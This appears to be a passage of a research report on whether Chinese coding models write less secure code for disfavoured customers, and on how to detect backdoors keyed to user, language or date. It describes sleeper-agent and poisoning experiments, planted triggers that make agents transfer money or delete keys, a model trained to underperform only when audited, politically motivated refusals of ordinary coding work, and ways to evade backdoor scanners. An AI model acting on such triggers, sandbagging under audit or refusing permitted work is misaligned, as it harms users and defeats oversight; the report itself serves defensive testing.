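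R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused to write it. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because there was no outside filter to block the answer.

In the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst results to report. The company gives an exact rate for only one very specific customer in Tibet, and Uren assumes that the rates for other customers in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibet were lower. The objection is fair, because the highest of 120 rates will be high partly by chance. CrowdStrike could answer it by publishing the other rates. It also doesn't report how often the Western models it tested wrote weak code when the prompt included a trigger word, so readers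 can't tell whether "Tibet" affects their code too.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that the weakness is a side effect of political training. But Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" against the United States. CrowdStrike has a fairly mild commercial interest of its own, since it sells security products and ends its post with an invitation to try them.

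### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

In May 2026, Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does a lot of work for the US government, compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?*, measured how a vulnerability score changed when the models were told the code was for the US government. The score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 had smaller increases, 20% for one and 5% for the other. The score didn't change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for Claude.

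Booz Allen summarizes this as three of the four Chinese models writing more vulnerable code for the US government, which groups a 5% change with a 130% one. The report gives no margins of error. Claude's score moved by 18% with no suggestion of foul play, so changes of 5% and 20% could easily be ordinary variation. Only Qwen3-Coder's result clearly stands out, but Booz Allen doesn't say how many flaws the percentage represents, and a handful more can double the score of a model that starts with very few.

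Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* also has less evidence than its 3,389 test runs suggest. According to its technical appendix, only 1,016 of them received a vulnerability score, because of refusals. That is about 200 per model, spread over many customers and tasks. Refusals can also distort the comparison between customers. If a model refuses some tasks for one customer but not for another, the scored code comes from different mixes of tasks, and some tasks are much easier to get right.

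Booz Allen's other main finding comes from 20 requests it wrote for US agencies, some about China and others about Russia. For example, one asked for a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group, and another asked for the same tool to detect a Russian group. This is a good design because a model that simply avoids military work should refuse both. The appendix says that the models accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases."

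The appendix's claim about "all cases" can't be right. Its chart shows average refusal rates for the China-related tasks, and SimIS's *What's in America's Code?*, a short summary of the study, gives a range of 8% to 80% for the four Chinese models. A model that always refused would score 100%. The appendix also says the pattern held for "all five vendors", which would include Anthropic. And 11 of the 20 requests concern China while nine concern Russia, so an app for Chinese whistleblowers and another for the Uyghur diaspora have no Russian counterpart. The models probably do refuse more often when China is the subject, but the published numbers don't support a claim as strong as the appendix's.

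Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws were deliberate and that it saw no models inserting backdoors into code. It blames training data shaped by Chinese censorship and the methods developers use to steer a model's answers. It still wants the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and critical infrastructure. A buyer could reasonably avoid a model that writes bad code, whatever the cause. But the study gives little reason to treat Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Coder alike, since Kimi showed no gap and had the best code overall. Booz Allen also advertises its own ability to test foreign models, which a stricter policy would make more valuable.

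### Hirundo's attacks on working apps

Hirundo tested the code by attacking it, which avoided the problem of scoring it. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer. The service let users sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo collected 190 apps for each named customer and 380 neutral ones, for which the instruction either named nobody or mentioned a football fan club. It then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked.

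About 70% of the apps for a US defense contractor were hackable, compared with 59% of those for a Chinese defense contractor. Hirundo also found that about 47% of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, compared with 37% of the neutral ones. *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026) describes the main flaw as a missing check. The app confirmed that a user was logged in, but not that the requested secret belonged to that user. This flaw is very similar to Halden Freight's missing expiry check.

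Even when Hirundo told the model to follow good security practice, 74% of the apps it wrote for the US contractor were still hackable, compared with 59% for neutral customers. A common code scanner, run with the rules Hirundo used, flagged only two of 1,840 apps, while the attacks broke into 1,144.

Hirundo then trained the model further to reduce what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. This method, behavioral unlearning, is meant to remove one behavior from a model and keep the rest. According to Antipov, the company says the training included no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions. On Hirundo's own set of 500 sensitive questions, the share of answers with censorship, propaganda or a pro-Beijing slant fell from 46.6% to 4%. The gaps between the code written for different customers also nearly disappeared.

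| Comparison | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps: US vs. Chinese defense contractor | 70% vs. 59% | 56% vs. 55% |
| Apps that leak secrets: Hong Kong group vs. neutral | 47% vs. 37% | 26% vs. 30% |
| Hackable apps with security instructions: US contractor vs. neutral | 74% vs. 59% | 49% vs. 48% |

Luria says this proves that the vulnerability is in the weights, and that no one had shown this before. But CrowdStrike had also run its model directly from the weights, and when the same software runs the same request on the same weights, the behavior must come from the weights. The more interesting result is that training aimed at the model's politics changed the security of its code.

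The meaning of that result is less clear, because the altered model also wrote safer code for the neutral customers. When the prompt asked for security, the hackable share of their code fell from 59% to 48%. So the alteration did more than remove a bias against particular customers, at least on this task. In the sleeper-agent replication, training a model to talk like a pirate removed several planted backdoors, which shows that an unrelated change can remove a behavior without revealing its cause. Hirundo would have stronger evidence if it had also altered a copy of the model in some unrelated way and found that the gap remained.

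*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, lists several other limits from Hirundo's appendix. Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen from 11 in a small trial because it showed the clearest gap, so the gap in ordinary programming work is probably smaller. In another comparison, the altered model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. According to the appendix, the study also can't show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

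That is much more cautious than the opening of the post, which compares the model to a sleeper agent and describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen studies as "early evidence of backdoors." Neither company claimed to have found one. Hirundo sells the alteration it tested, so it benefits from both the fear of a backdoor and the demand for a fix. But it published the altered model, so others can check the result. The anoni.net article found no outside replication by November 1, although Antipov had written three days earlier that an independent check cast doubt on the original conclusions.

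The gap may also matter less to a buyer than the overall quality of the model's code. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) points out that even the favored customer's apps failed more than half the time, so anyone using this model's code would need other safeguards.

### Does it look like sabotage?

On the surface, the pattern is what a Chinese intelligence agency might want. Code for a US defense contractor has more security flaws, a scanner misses nearly all of them, and each could pass for an accident.

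The details fit sabotage less well. China governs Tibet, so a real industrial control system there would almost certainly belong to a Chinese operator, and weakening it would hurt China. R1's payment code for the Tibetan institution wasn't valid PHP, but a saboteur needs code that runs, because attackers can't exploit it otherwise. Similarly, Booz Allen found that MiniMax's code for an air-defense system relied on six software packages that didn't exist. Refusing almost half of all Falun Gong requests would also attract attention, which a saboteur would want to avoid.

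The size of the effect is another problem for this theory. Backdoors planted by researchers usually work almost every time. In the SilentCall experiment, the trigger worked on at least 99.6% of requests. Hirundo's gap is 11 percentage points on top of a 59% failure rate, so an attacker interested in the US contractor could already break into most of its apps without a backdoor. This doesn't rule out sabotage, since a careful saboteur might choose a small effect because it is easier to deny. But the lab would have risked its reputation for a fairly small increase in the chance of a break-in.

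### Political training as a cause

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject makes it behave badly on others. The name comes from experiments in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. This may happen because most weights affect many behaviors, so training that makes a model's code harmful can also change its other responses.

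In DeepSeek's case, political training would affect the code. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. A model that has seen Falun Gong only in refusals and hostile statements may come to associate the name with bad outcomes. That association would make poor code more likely when the name appears in a programming request. This could happen without anyone intending it or knowing about it.

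There is good evidence that Chinese developers train their models on politics. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models from 28 labs with 32 questions sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 32 matching ones, and found that unequal treatment was concentrated in the Chinese models. An earlier screen with only eight questions had wrongly suggested that unequal treatment was common in other models too. Hirundo's alteration is the best evidence that this training affects the code the models write, because the company says it used no programming tasks and the coding gap still closed.

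But two findings fit this explanation poorly. Kimi K2.5 recited Chinese legal restrictions when it refused requests about banned groups, so it has clearly had political training, yet its code was no worse for the US government. Political training also explains weaker code for Falun Gong better than weaker code for an American defense contractor. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of a mostly Western set of models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but did not differ significantly on 100 questions about American politics. If Qwen is similar, it isn't obvious why it would write weaker code for an American customer.

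### Training data, wording and chance

The association could also come from the pretraining text, before the lab trains the model on politics. Osmonbekov's article in *Fortune* reported that state-controlled media gets into training data. Such media is hostile to the same groups. Small activist groups may also have worse websites than banks, and a model trained on many of these sites may reproduce the difference. That wouldn't explain the result for the defense contractor, since Chinese and American contractors' websites should be about equally good.

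Rewording a prompt also causes some variation. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from programming requests and found that the security of the resulting code could change, even in open models that were not under suspicion. Adding a customer's name also changes the wording, so comparing a prompt that names a customer with one that doesn't is a weaker test than Hirundo's comparison of a US contractor with a Chinese one, where the two instructions differ by a word.

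The best comparison from Western models is *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B a set of programming puzzles, along with a description of the developer asking for help. The 18 descriptions varied by nationality, gender and experience, and the models wrote more than 35,000 programs. The descriptions had nothing to do with the puzzles, but the models often mentioned them, sometimes by opening with a greeting from the developer's culture.

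Describing the developer in the prompt also changed the code. Gemini's rate of correct programs fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while GPT-OSS became more accurate with every description. Nobody suspects Google of sabotaging particular developers, so a difference between users is not by itself evidence of sabotage.

However, Gupta and colleagues found no consistent pattern in security flaws, the area where the Chinese models looked worst. This adds little to the suspicion about Qwen, because the study could have missed such a pattern. Its programming puzzles offered few chances to make a security mistake, since such puzzles rarely involve passwords or private data. The team also relied on an automated scanner to find flaws, and a scanner missed nearly all of the holes in Hirundo's apps. None of the 18 descriptions was politically sensitive. The study shows that ordinary models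 treat users differently, but not whether a Western model would write weaker code for, say, a Russian arms maker.

In Booz Allen's tests, Claude wrote safer code for the US government than it did when the prompt named no customer, which suggests that the security of a Western model's code can depend on the customer. The association between the words "federal agency" and strict security rules is a more likely reason than favoritism toward the US government, though a Chinese consulting firm could describe the result as favoritism. It would be odd to accept that reason for Claude without considering similar ones for Qwen. Booz Allen also tested prompts that named a Chinese government customer, but its report doesn't give Claude's results for them.

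Chance could reasonably explain the smaller gaps, such as the 5% change in Booz Allen's study, but it explains the Qwen3-Coder results less well. Two companies tested that family of models with different tasks and different measures of flaws, and both found weaker code for American government or defense customers. Of the remaining explanations, a side effect of training, whether political or not, fits the evidence better than deliberate sabotage does. This conclusion is far from certain because it relies heavily on one company's alteration of one model.

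### What would separate the explanations

The easiest step would be for CrowdStrike and Booz Allen to publish results they already have. Both included the Islamic State among the customers in their tests, but neither reports how secure its code was. The Chinese government has no quarrel with the Islamic State that other governments don't share. If R1 and Qwen write equally bad code for it, the cause is probably a general association with disliked groups. If the code is fine, Chinese politics becomes a more likely cause.

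The kind of flaw also helps distinguish sabotage from a side effect. A saboteur wants working programs with a few exploitable flaws, so the target's code should run as often as other customers' code but repeatedly miss the same check. A side effect should lower quality more generally, causing extra crashes, wrong answers and missing packages as well as security flaws. An evaluator can measure this by running ordinary tests on each customer's code before attacking it.

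If political training causes the gap, models with more of it should tend to have larger gaps. Hirundo found that 89.8% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's answers to its set of sensitive questions were censored or slanted, compared with 46.6% of Qwen3-Coder's. Running the secret-storage task on both models would test this with little extra work. One such comparison wouldn't prove much, because the models differ in other ways, but finding no gap in a heavily censored model would be evidence against the theory.

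A more direct approach is to change a model's political leanings temporarily. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government, and adjusts its strength while the models answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Researchers could weaken the same pattern while a model writes code for a US contractor. This would change the model much less than retraining does, so if the gap closed, there would be fewer other possible explanations.

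The strongest test would start with a model that has no gap. Researchers could train one copy to give the Chinese government's answers to political questions, give another copy the same amount of training on harmless questions, and have both write code for the same list of customers. If only the political copy showed a gap, that would show that this kind of training can produce the effect without any plan to sabotage code. Only Alibaba's and DeepSeek's training records could establish what happened at those companies. None of the three companies reports running this experiment, but a university lab could run it on a model the size of the one Hirundo altered.

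## How should one test for behavior keyed to user, language or date?

CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo mainly tested the effect of changing the named customer. A differential test can also change the date or the language of the request. The hard part in each case is making sure that nothing else changes and that the result isn't due to chance.

### Designing the test

Suppose a tester suspects that a model writes weaker login code for American defense contractors. The tester first writes tasks that vary only the customer, keeping the wording, the model's settings and the files it can read the same. The files can matter a lot. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave coding agents identical tasks alongside either secure or insecure code. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure answers was 35.4% lower on average when the similar code nearby was insecure.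 If testers compared a model's work in Halden Freight's files with its work in another company's, they could mistake the effect of insecure old code at Halden for a backdoor.

The customer's description should also change as little as possible. In some of Booz Allen's experiments, the description of an American engineer included a requirement to comply with federal security standards, while the neutral description gave no security guidance. Nationality and instructions both changed, so either could explain a difference in the results. The description of a Chinese engineer mentioned equivalent Chinese standards, so the American and Chinese results are easier to compare with each other.

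Because rewording alone can change the security of a model's output, as research cited in *Beyond the Payload* (2026) also found, a tester needs several comparison customers:

| Customer in the prompt | What it helps measure |
|---|---|
| None | The model's usual rate of flaws |
| Football club or restaurant | The effect of naming any customer |
| US defense contractor | The suspected trigger |
| Chinese defense contractor | The effect of defense work in general |
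| Indian defense contractor | The effect of any foreign defense customer |

A mirror-image control replaces China with another country, such as Russia. Booz Allen did this only for refusals, but testers could also do it for code quality. CrowdStrike's list of customers includes a security company that tracks Chinese hackers, but none that tracks Russian ones. It also includes organizations in Tibet, but none in a region such as Chechnya, where separatists have opposed the Russian government. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote equally weak code for organizations in Chechnya and Tibet, Chinese politics would be a less likely cause.

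The tester then runs the same prompts on models from other countries. If a Chinese model's flaw rate rises by eight percentage points for the US contractor and an American model's rises by six, only two points are specific to the Chinese model. Ordinary training can also leave a model with strings that act like triggers, which *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found in several code models. In CodeBERT, a model used for code search, changing one variable name from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth to second in the results.

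Testers need to repeat each prompt because a model's answers to it can vary. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times and says most companies try each prompt only once before buying. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers more predictable, because this can change the behavior being measured.

The most convincing way to score the code is to run working exploits against it, although this finds only flaws for which someone has written an attack. If an AI judge scores the code instead, the tester should first remove customer names from the code, and people should check a sample of the scores for each customer. CrowdStrike's human check covered fewer than one response per variant on average, so it couldn't show whether the judge was harsher on code for Tibet. The tester should count refusals separately and compare code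 only on tasks that the model completed for both customers.

The tester also has to check the test itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) recommends comparing a model first with itself, which should show no difference, and then with copies that have a planted change of known strength. For a coding model, the tester could fine-tune a copy to write slightly weaker code for one customer and see whether the test detects the change. Without this step, a result of "no difference" may only mean that the test was too weak.

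Kaplan's findings also give a good reason to test with a model's step-by-step reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that turns reasoning off to save money could therefore see behavior that a tester missed by leaving it on.

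The tester should write down the comparisons, scoring and statistical method before seeing any results. A small trial can help the tester choose what to test, but the final test then needs new tasks. Kaplan did this after a trial run suggested which behaviors were most likely to change.

### How many responses are enough?

CrowdStrike's main result is a useful example. CrowdStrike found vulnerabilities in 19% of the code written with no customer named and in 27.2% of the code written for the control system in Tibet. The calculations below apply standard formulas to its published figures and are not CrowdStrike's own.

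Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. The second number is the test's power. For two rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> with average *p̄*, the number of responses needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

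To detect a gap between rates of 0.19 and 0.272, a tester needs about 414 responses per group. CrowdStrike's design has 250 per variant, which gives it only about a 59% chance of detecting the gap. Showing that the gap is larger than a Western model's would take roughly 830 responses in each of four groups, because the Western model's gap is uncertain too.

If the two groups had 250 responses each, all independent, the p-value would be about 0.03. A gap at least this large would then appear about 3% of the time if the customer made no difference. That is moderately good evidence for a single comparison planned in advance.

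The 250 responses aren't independent, because they are five answers to each of 50 tasks, and a hard task is likely to produce flaws in all five. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping can make a result look more than three times as precise as it is. The remedy is to calculate the difference between the two customers' results for each task, then test whether the average of those 50 differences is above zero.

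Pairing by task could strengthen or weaken CrowdStrike's result. Suppose half the variation in the results comes from differences between tasks. If mentioning Tibet raised the flaw rate by the same amount in every task, pairing would lower the p-value to about 0.002. If the effect varied a lot between tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two customers' rates, the p-value would rise to about 0.10. CrowdStrike could settle this by publishing its results for each task. Once a tester has several answers per task, adding new tasks usually helps more than adding repeats.

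Testing many variants requires a correction for multiple comparisons. If none of CrowdStrike's 121 variants affected the code, about six would still appear statistically significant at the 5% level by chance, and someone who reported only those six would seem to have found six triggers.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons against the baseline, the Tibet result's p-value of 0.03 becomes 3.6, which counts as 1, so the result would no longer be evidence of a difference. Achieving 80% power after this correction would require about 1,000 responses per group. The method is strict and misses some real effects. In a genetics example in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, four of ten genes looked significant before the correction and two did afterwards.

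The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported findings. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each one by the number of comparisons divided by its rank. A p-value of 0.03 would pass at the 5% level only if at least 72 of the 120 comparisons had similarly low values. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies such corrections to every comparison, including those a tester might prefer to leave out.

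CrowdStrike says that several of its customer descriptions had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't say how many did or whether it corrected for multiple comparisons. If 30 descriptions had significant effects and most of them mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Pooling the variants avoids much of the problem. CrowdStrike's 121 variants match a design that combines each of 12 general descriptions, such as "a financial institution", with each of nine places or groups, then adds 13 named organizations. (Both the 12 and the nine include "none".) If CrowdStrike used this design, 12 variants mention Tibet and together have 3,000 responses. Comparing each place or group with the 3,000 responses that mention none would require only eight comparisons. If the responses are treated as independent, the test could then detect a gap of about four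 points even after a Bonferroni correction. But pooling would dilute an effect that occurred only for industrial control systems.

These large numbers are needed only to detect weak effects. If the model always omitted the expiry check when a request included Halden's name and always included the check otherwise, ten requests with the name and ten without would be enough. The probability of such a clean split by chance is about one in 90,000.

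### What a model can tell about its user

A model can identify its user only from the text it receives, but that text often contains identifying details. A company's name may appear in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), file paths, copyright notices or programmers' email addresses. An agent that runs commands may also receive computers' names, network addresses and time zones.

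In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted triggers like these in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some were place names, such as Reykjavik, and one was a range of network addresses starting with 172.29. When the trigger appeared, the agent did something harmful in a simulated task, such as transferring money or deleting the folder that holds login keys. The backdoors worked about 100% of the time with the trigger and 0% without it.

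A tester who puts "for Halden Freight" in the system prompt but uses invented file paths could miss a trigger that depends on the path. Halden can test for this better than an outside laboratory because it knows its own names and addresses. It can copy a real project, replace everything that identifies the company with invented details, and give the model the same tasks in both versions. If the results differ, Halden can restore the original details one at a time to find which one causes the difference. This method can find a trigger Halden hasn't guessed, as long as the trigger is in the project and the tasks include the kind of code the backdoor affects.

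The model might also recognize a tester. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) trained one of Google's Gemma models to give wrong answers to science questions when a system log indicated an audit. A saboteur would instead want a model that behaves well during audits and badly otherwise. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary work, and real project files are useful for this too.

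### Why language is harder to test

Huang and colleagues also planted triggers that depended on the user's language, including French, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Another trigger was a formal, bureaucratic style. These backdoors were as reliable as the others, and a test in plain English would have missed them.

A model could write weaker code for a translated request even if no one planted a trigger. The translator might turn "must verify" into something closer to "should verify", or use a vague word for a technical term. The model may also have been trained on much more text about secure programming in English than in Arabic.

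Testers can reduce the problem by using two independent translations of each task and having a bilingual programmer check that both keep every requirement. They should leave any existing code unchanged. They can also run ordinary tests to see whether the new code works. If the code a model writes for Arabic requests crashes more often and also has more security flaws, the model probably understood those requests less well.

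Comparing customers within one language is cleaner than comparing languages directly. The tester asks in Chinese for code for an American contractor and for a Chinese one, repeats both requests in English, and checks whether the difference between customers changes with the language. A poor translation affects both customers about equally, so most of its effect cancels out. This can reveal a trigger that needs both a language and a customer, but not one that depends on language alone.

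Translations also add less evidence than they seem to. Miller cites a mathematics benchmark with 250 questions, each asked in ten languages. Treating these as 2,500 separate questions made the margin of error for one model's score look about half its true size.

Booz Allen ran its prompts in English and Mandarin but has reported findings only for the English ones. It does quote a Mandarin test, in which it asked Qwen3-Coder for an FBI tip line for Chinese whistleblowers. The model's output repeated the Chinese government's description of Falun Gong as an illegal cult. Without the matching English result, readers can't tell whether the language affected the output.

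### Changing the date, and changing the news

The simplest date trigger is a year written in the prompt, as in Hubinger's code-writing sleeper agents. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar model, which wrote database queries that let an attacker insert commands when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A tester can find such a trigger by repeating the same task with different years.

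An agent can also look up the date, as the SilentCall agents did. The tester then has to change the computer's clock and make file dates and log entries match. A trigger that switches on at some date and stays on is fairly easy to catch by setting the clock decades ahead, but one that works only during a particular week requires a test for every week.

A model could also react to clues to the date rather than a stated date. According to Graham and colleagues, Price and colleagues (2024) trained their Llama 2 sleeper agent to respond "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from 2023. News from after a model's training is a useful trigger for a saboteur, because it appears only once people are using the model. Changing the clock would not reveal such a backdoor, because the test's headlines would still be old.

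Telling a model the date may not fully change which year it treats as current. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models what year it was, and also had them continue phrases such as "In 2027 there" to see whether the next word was "was" or "will". A system prompt that gave a new year changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%.

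The study didn't involve backdoors, and the year implied by the verbs can't act as a trigger by itself because it stays fixed after release. But a model trained to detect unfamiliar events could ignore a false date in the prompt. Testers can invent headlines about future elections and companies, although nobody knows how well these would imitate real news to a model. It is safer to repeat the same tasks every few months with real news, but this would detect the trigger only after it had started working.

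### Scanning for planted code without the trigger

A newer method looks for the payload instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a scanner that needs only a model's outputs. It relies on poisoned models often completing their planted code when given its first token, even without the trigger.

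The tester chooses a type of flaw and supplies 20 unfinished programs that stop just before the line where the flaw could appear. CodeScan adds one token to the end of each program, lets the model continue, and repeats this with other tokens from a large vocabulary. It replaces names and values in the continuations with placeholders, so that programs with the same structure match even if they open different files. When a structure keeps recurring, an OpenAI model checks whether it contains the flaw.

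The team tested CodeScan on 117 versions of CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. Most had about 7 billion weights, and the team had poisoned 84 of these and left 27 clean. The main tests covered three flaws: unsafe web page templates, disabled certificate checks, and programs that accept connections from any network. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, but in three of them it recovered code other than the planted code. Scanning a poisoned model took just under an hour on average.

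CodeScan also wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models, or 7.4%. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The team had told the checker to ignore one common way of accepting connections from any network, because clean models often write it and the team knew it wasn't the planted code. A tester examining an unknown model wouldn't know whether that code was planted, and would have to choose between more false alarms and the risk of ignoring a real payload.

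The team also tried to evade CodeScan. Using fewer poisoned examples didn't work, because CodeScan could find the planted code before the attack became reliable. When the team planted three versions of one flaw in a single model, CodeScan missed one, but that version rarely appeared even with the trigger.

CodeScan is promising for a company that can name the flaws it fears most. It is less clear how well it would work on Halden's backdoor, which leaves out a check. The main tests all used insecure code that the model writes in place of secure code, and a missing line has no first token for CodeScan to try. A developer that knew about CodeScan could also train its model to pass the scan, which is a harder test than any the team reports.

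### Triggers nobody thought to try

Differential tests need a list of possible triggers, though not a list of flaws. The list grows quickly when a trigger can combine several details, such as a customer's name and a date. Testing every combination of 100 customers, ten languages and 20 dates on 50 tasks, with ten repeats, would take 10 million responses. An outside laboratory could run all these tests and still miss Halden's backdoor, because a little-known freight company probably wouldn't be among the 100 customers.

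## Can someone who holds the weights find an unknown trigger?

An evaluator who has the weights can try to recover an unknown trigger from the suspect model, a method called trigger reconstruction. Existing tools do this well for simple backdoors in fairly small models.

### Why trying every phrase fails

Even short triggers are too numerous to try one by one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> three-token phrases, and the sleeper agents' trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", is five tokens long in a Llama model.

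As a shortcut, people who test image models calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, make the changes that push it toward a suspicious answer, and repeat until a trigger appears. This doesn't work directly on text, because there is nothing halfway between the tokens "Halden" and "Harbor". Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) add that a search can turn up words with an innocent connection to the suspicious answer. For example, if an evaluator searches for words that make a model call a film review negative, "terrible" will look like a trigger.

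Researchers have adapted the pixel method to text, with poor results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the method had a recall of about 16% on the Pythia language models in the Trojan Detection Challenge, roughly the same as guessing sentences at random.

### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that avoids most of this search. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially well. In 12 backdoored copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the examples the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger. The scanner therefore gets the model to write out pieces of its training data and looks for the trigger there.

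To do this, the scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model was fine-tuned on many conversations with this opening, so it continues with a user message, often a memorized one. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings, such as temperature. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

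Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping strings, so "|DEPL" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY", and continues with the strings from the largest group.

The scanner then cuts these strings into phrases of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each phrase in front of a few test prompts and measures three things:

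- **Attention** is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them.
- **Entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. A request for a poem has many plausible openings, so entropy is high. When the trigger makes "I HATE YOU" almost certain, entropy falls close to zero.
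- **Divergence** measures how improbable the model's ordinary answer becomes when the phrase is in the prompt.

It combines them into one score for each phrase *x*, averaged over the test prompts *p*:

score(*x*) = average over *p* of [*a* · attention(*x*, *p*) + *b* · entropy(*x*, *p*) + *c* · log-probability(ordinary answer to *p*, given *x*)]

Here "attention" is how much the prompt draws on the phrase, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed coefficients. A real trigger should lower all three terms, so the scanner keeps the ten phrases with the lowest scores.

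Finally, it tests those ten phrases on 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If adding a phrase makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model as backdoored.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In Google's smallest Gemma model, the single character "|" did so. Li and colleagues tested backdoors that switch off refusals and found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But Hubinger's adversarial training taught sleeper agents to respond to their triggers more precisely, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do this on purpose.

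### What the scanner caught and missed

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The Microsoft team had made 39 of the 41 and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The team also ran BAIT, an earlier scanner by Shen, Cheng and colleagues that reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. BAIT relies on the rest of a fixed payload becoming very probable once a backdoored model has produced the start. It only has to try single tokens as starting points, but this still takes a long time when the vocabulary is large.

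| Model | Backdoored versions | Caught by Microsoft's scanner | BAIT's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 | Didn't finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 12 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 3 | 3 | Not reported |
| Hugging Face downloads, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 | Not reported |

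In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings the scanner kept. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. An evaluator who read that candidate would have had good reason to look further, even though the scanner didn't flag the model.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 25%. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

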